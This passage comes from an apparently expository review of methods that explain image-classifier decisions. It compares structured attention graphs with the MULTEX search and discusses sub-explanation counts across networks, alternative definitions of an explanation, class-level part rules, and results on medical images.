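The graph explains a network's decision on one photograph, which is little evidence of how the network behaves in general. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran the beam search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs for each of 13 networks and compared the averages. Some of the networks were convolutional, like those in the 2021 paper, and others were transformers, which divide an image into pieces and pass information between them.

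The researchers distinguished two ways a network can recognize an object that is partly hidden. A "disjunctive" network can classify the object confidently from any of several small groups of patches, so if one group is incomplete, it can use another. A "compositional" network combines many patches, and losing one lowers its confidence only a little.

To measure the second kind of behaviour, they took each minimal sufficient explanation and removed patches one at a time, as in the lower levels of a structured attention graph. Each smaller set of patches is a sub-explanation. By definition, its confidence is below 90% of the full image's, but it may still reach 80% or 50%. Suppose three patches together reach 92%. If removing any one leaves 15%, there are no sub-explanations above 50%. If removing any one leaves 80% and removing any two leaves 55%, there are six.

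| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Sub-explanations reaching 80% | Sub-explanations reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |

Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network whose designers borrowed ideas from transformers. At the 50% mark, these two had 16 to 24 times as many sub-explanations as the older networks, so they were far more compositional.

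The number of explanations separates the networks less clearly. Jiang and colleagues describe convolutional networks as disjunctive because most had many small explanations. That description fits the ResNet50 versions trained with newer methods, which had about 10 explanations of six patches each. But VGG19 and the older ResNet50 had fewer explanations than Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T had both many small explanations and thousands of sub-explanations, so a network can be disjunctive and compositional at once.

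The averages in the thousands also need care. A set of six patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten explanations of six patches each could have at most 620 sub-explanations in total. ConvNeXt-T's average is more than eight times that. Either a minority of images with very large explanations raises the average, or the program counts the same set more than once when it removes patches in different orders.

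To find the cause of the difference, Jiang and colleagues changed the design of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T step by step and retrained them. Narrowing the area from which the layers take input reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then removed almost 80% of the rest, taking ConvNeXt from 3,090 to 673 and Swin from 4,276 to 943. Both methods rescale the signals inside a network. Batch normalization does this separately for each channel, which roughly corresponds to one visual feature, while layer normalization works across channels. The researchers suggest that a few strong features can dominate the answer when nothing balances the channels against each other.

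The ConvNeXt comparison is the more convincing of the two. Both versions had 9.31 explanations per image, averaging 6.56 patches before the swap and 6.50 after it, so their average size can't account for the fall. The swap also lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Training matters as well as design. When the transformer DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, its sub-explanations fell from 2,408 to 468.

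The size of the gap depends on the masking. When the masking used plain grey instead of blur, Swin-T's sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ResNet50's from 297 to 234. Swin-T then had about six times as many as ResNet50, down from about 24 times.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues masked photographs according to what mattered to one network and tested other networks on the result. Whether part of a photograph is enough for recognition depends on the network as well as the photograph. For example, Swin-T recognised a bakery with a confidence of 0.83 from the parts chosen for it, but VGG19's confidence from the same parts was only 0.08.

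### A rival search

Hana Chockler and David Kelly of King's College London and Daniel Kroening of Amazon first published *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* in 2023 and revised it in 2025. They call the structured attention graph "pioneering" but object to its definition of an explanation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that, with everything else masked, gets the same top answer from the classifier as the whole photograph. The classifier's confidence does not matter unless the user sets a minimum.

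Their program, MULTEX, masks many combinations of regions and uses the results to estimate each pixel's responsibility for the answer. In principle, a pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that includes it. The program then shows the classifier only what lies under a circular "searchlight" at a random spot. If the answer is wrong, it enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with more responsibility. Once the answer is right, it removes unneeded pixels. After many searches, it keeps a set of explanations that overlap no more than the user allows.

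Chockler and colleagues compared the two programs on ResNet50. In the main test, explanations could not overlap and had to reach 90% of the original confidence. MULTEX also had to preserve the top answer. Their counts give the following shares of photographs with more than one explanation:

| Collection | Structured attention graph search | MULTEX |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (3,923 photographs) | 30% | 48% |
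| Pascal VOC (1,449) | 21% | 36% |
| ECSSD (1,000) | 27% | 45% |

The new figure of 30% is a useful outside check on how often an image has several explanations. Two tables in the 2021 paper conflict on this rate for VGGNet when explanations may not share patches: one implies at most 21%, the other at least 43%. The new figure falls between them, but it is for a different network, so we can't use it to tell which table is right.

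Despite its extra condition, MULTEX found more explanations than the older search, which probably misses some. Its explanations were also smaller, covering about 8% of the image compared with 14%, which leaves more room for other explanations. MULTEX took 15 seconds per image, and the older program took 10.

But a finer search can also find explanations outside the labeled object. In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 classified as "racket", MULTEX found three explanations. Two included part of the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23 each, and the third was a piece of the player's shorts, with 0.25. Chockler and colleagues argue that a tool that gives only one explanation could miss such an error. This is a good reason to look for more than one explanation, but it does not prove that the network relied on the shorts when the racket was also visible.

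When the researchers dropped the 90% requirement and asked only for the same top answer, MULTEX found several explanations in 92% of the ImageNet photographs instead of 48%. The network and the photographs were the same, so the change in definition alone accounts for the difference.

### Which objections hold

One objection is that the structured attention graph is not a black-box method, because it needs the network's gradients, which the owner of a commercial model may not reveal. This is true of the program that Shitole and colleagues used, which uses gradients to compute the saliency map that guides its search. The search itself needs only the classifier's outputs, so a map made without gradients, such as one from RISE, could replace the original, although the results might change.

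Chockler and colleagues also criticise the fixed grid because it can cut across the parts of the image that matter. Their higher counts support this, although the two programs also differ in other ways. The definition does not require a grid, which Shitole and colleagues chose for simplicity, mentioning irregular regions as an alternative.

Jiang and colleagues found that the average number of full explanations per image ranged from about 7 to 13 across 13 networks. The objection that the definition admits "potentially thousands" of explanations for one image is based on a misreading of this study. Chockler and colleagues credit the study with that discovery, but the thousands it reports are sub-explanations, which by definition are not sufficient.

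In theory, an image can have a very large number of minimal explanations under both definitions. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with n pixels has at most "n choose n/2" of them (with n/2 rounded down), because no minimal explanation can contain another. Their example is an all-green image and a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green, so any half of the pixels is a minimal explanation. For 49 patches, the same formula gives a limit of about 63 trillion.

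The most serious objection is that a set of patches can count as an explanation of one class even when the classifier would predict another class from those patches. Suppose a classifier gives the full image 0.40 for "cup" and 0.30 for "bowl", and a set of patches needs at least 0.36 for "cup" to be sufficient. A set that gets 0.37 for "cup" and 0.50 for "bowl" then counts as an explanation of "cup", although the classifier would label it "bowl".

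This can only happen when the original confidence is below about 0.56, because above that, 90% of the confidence is more than one half and no other category can score higher. Chockler and colleagues found that the explained category was the top answer in 94% of cases on ImageNet, 86% on ECSSD and 84% on Pascal VOC. The flaw therefore affects a minority of cases, and the program could avoid it by also checking the top answer.

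They also lowered the threshold from 90% to 1% of the original confidence, and the explained category was then the top answer in only 2% of cases. This confirms that the threshold matters, but a set that keeps 1% of the confidence is not sufficient by the 2021 paper's definition.

A rule based only on the top answer has the opposite weakness, because one of 1,000 categories can come first with very little confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give the example of an image of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6. A small set of pixels preserved the answer, but with a confidence of only 0.04. They warn that such explanations can be poor and offer a version that must keep both the top answer and a chosen share of the original confidence. If that share is 90%, their version is the Oregon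 State threshold with the added requirement that the top answer stay the same.

Chockler and colleagues also misdescribe the user study, citing it as showing that people value several explanations because these increase their confidence in the classification. Shitole and colleagues measured students' predictions and their confidence in those predictions, not whether they valued the explanations or trusted the classifier more. Greater trust would not have been a clear success, since a good explanation should make people trust a wrong answer less.

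### When more pixels change the answer

Shitole and colleagues called it a "reasonable assumption" that revealing more of an image never lowers a classifier's confidence. Kelly and Chockler give a counterexample in which ResNet50 classified a whole photograph as "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and gave the same answer when shown only a small set of its pixels. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph to that set (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

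A few pixels are only a tiny part of a patch, so this example doesn't show that the assumption fails on a 7 by 7 grid. Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that it does, using a photograph of a harvester. Three small sets of patches gave 116%, 117% and 135% of the full image's confidence, so revealing the rest of the photograph must have lowered the confidence.

These exceptions weaken the case for reading the graph as a logical rule. Revealing one more patch can undo the classification, so an explanation at the top of the graph doesn't reliably show what happens when more of the image is visible. The exceptions don't affect the confidences in the graph or the correct answers in the user study, because the program measures these directly.

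Kelly and Chockler also propose "complete" explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. Showing only the pixels in the explanation must preserve the answer, and masking them in the full image must change it. In the invented image, where a masked version passes only if it shows both A and B or both C and D, A and B are not complete because masking them leaves C and D, which still pass. A, B and C together are complete because masking them leaves only D, which fails. A, B and D are also complete, so this definition does not guarantee a single explanation either.

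Complete explanations can also be large. With the group's own program, those that matched the original confidence took up about 53% of the image on average, while sufficient ones took up about 4%. A single complete explanation would take the alternatives into account, but it would cover about half the photograph and not show which parts work together.

### Rules for whole classes

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), the second of whom also co-wrote the 2021 paper, point out in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* that the graph explains only one image at a time and takes people a long time to understand. They instead used the beam search to produce short rules for a whole category, such as "head, wing and beak" for a species of bird.

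They replaced the grid with irregular regions that follow the colours and edges of the image. People labelled the object parts in a small share of the photographs, 15% per category for the birds and cars. For each unlabelled photograph, the program finds a similar labelled one, matches the regions and copies the part names. Beam search then finds sufficient sets of regions, which the program translates into sets of part names. Finally, the program picks the set that applies to the most images, removes those images, and repeats until no images are left or it reaches a limit on the number of rules.

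The copied names were correct for 84% of regions on average across 158 ImageNet categories. If errors were independent, all the names in a three-part rule would be correct about 60% of the time. The true figure may differ because errors in neighbouring regions probably occur together. Some rules will still name parts that the network did not use.

Rathore and Tadepalli tested the rules on the 30% of images they had set aside, and counted each image only towards the first rule that covered it. An image with several explanations may fit several rules, so the share shown for a later rule can understate how often it applies. They also caution that the same rule may hold for more than one category. "Head, wing and beak" lists parts that were enough to recognise one species, but it does not distinguish that species from another. The rules are shorter than a set of graphs, but coverage does not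 measure whether they help people understand the network.

### Strawberries and tumours

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the number of explanations depends partly on what is in the picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a program that searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's output. In a photograph with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, the program usually keeps one or a few and masks the rest. Sensitivity-based maps mark all the strawberries, because each one influences the output.

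A photograph of several strawberries may have several explanations simply because the network can recognise each strawberry separately. This reveals less about the network than finding that it can recognise a single bird from either its head or its wing. Shitole and colleagues did not separate these two cases in their count, so some of the images with several explanations may just contain several objects.

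Medical images, by contrast, may rarely have more than one explanation. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) worked with brain scans from 110 patients and 1,250 photographs of skin lesions. They used a program that can find several explanations for an image, but report that these "do not occur in our datasets". This is probably because the evidence for a tumour is often in one place, though the small number of categories or the search settings may also contribute. The figures from ImageNet therefore can't be assumed to hold for medical images.
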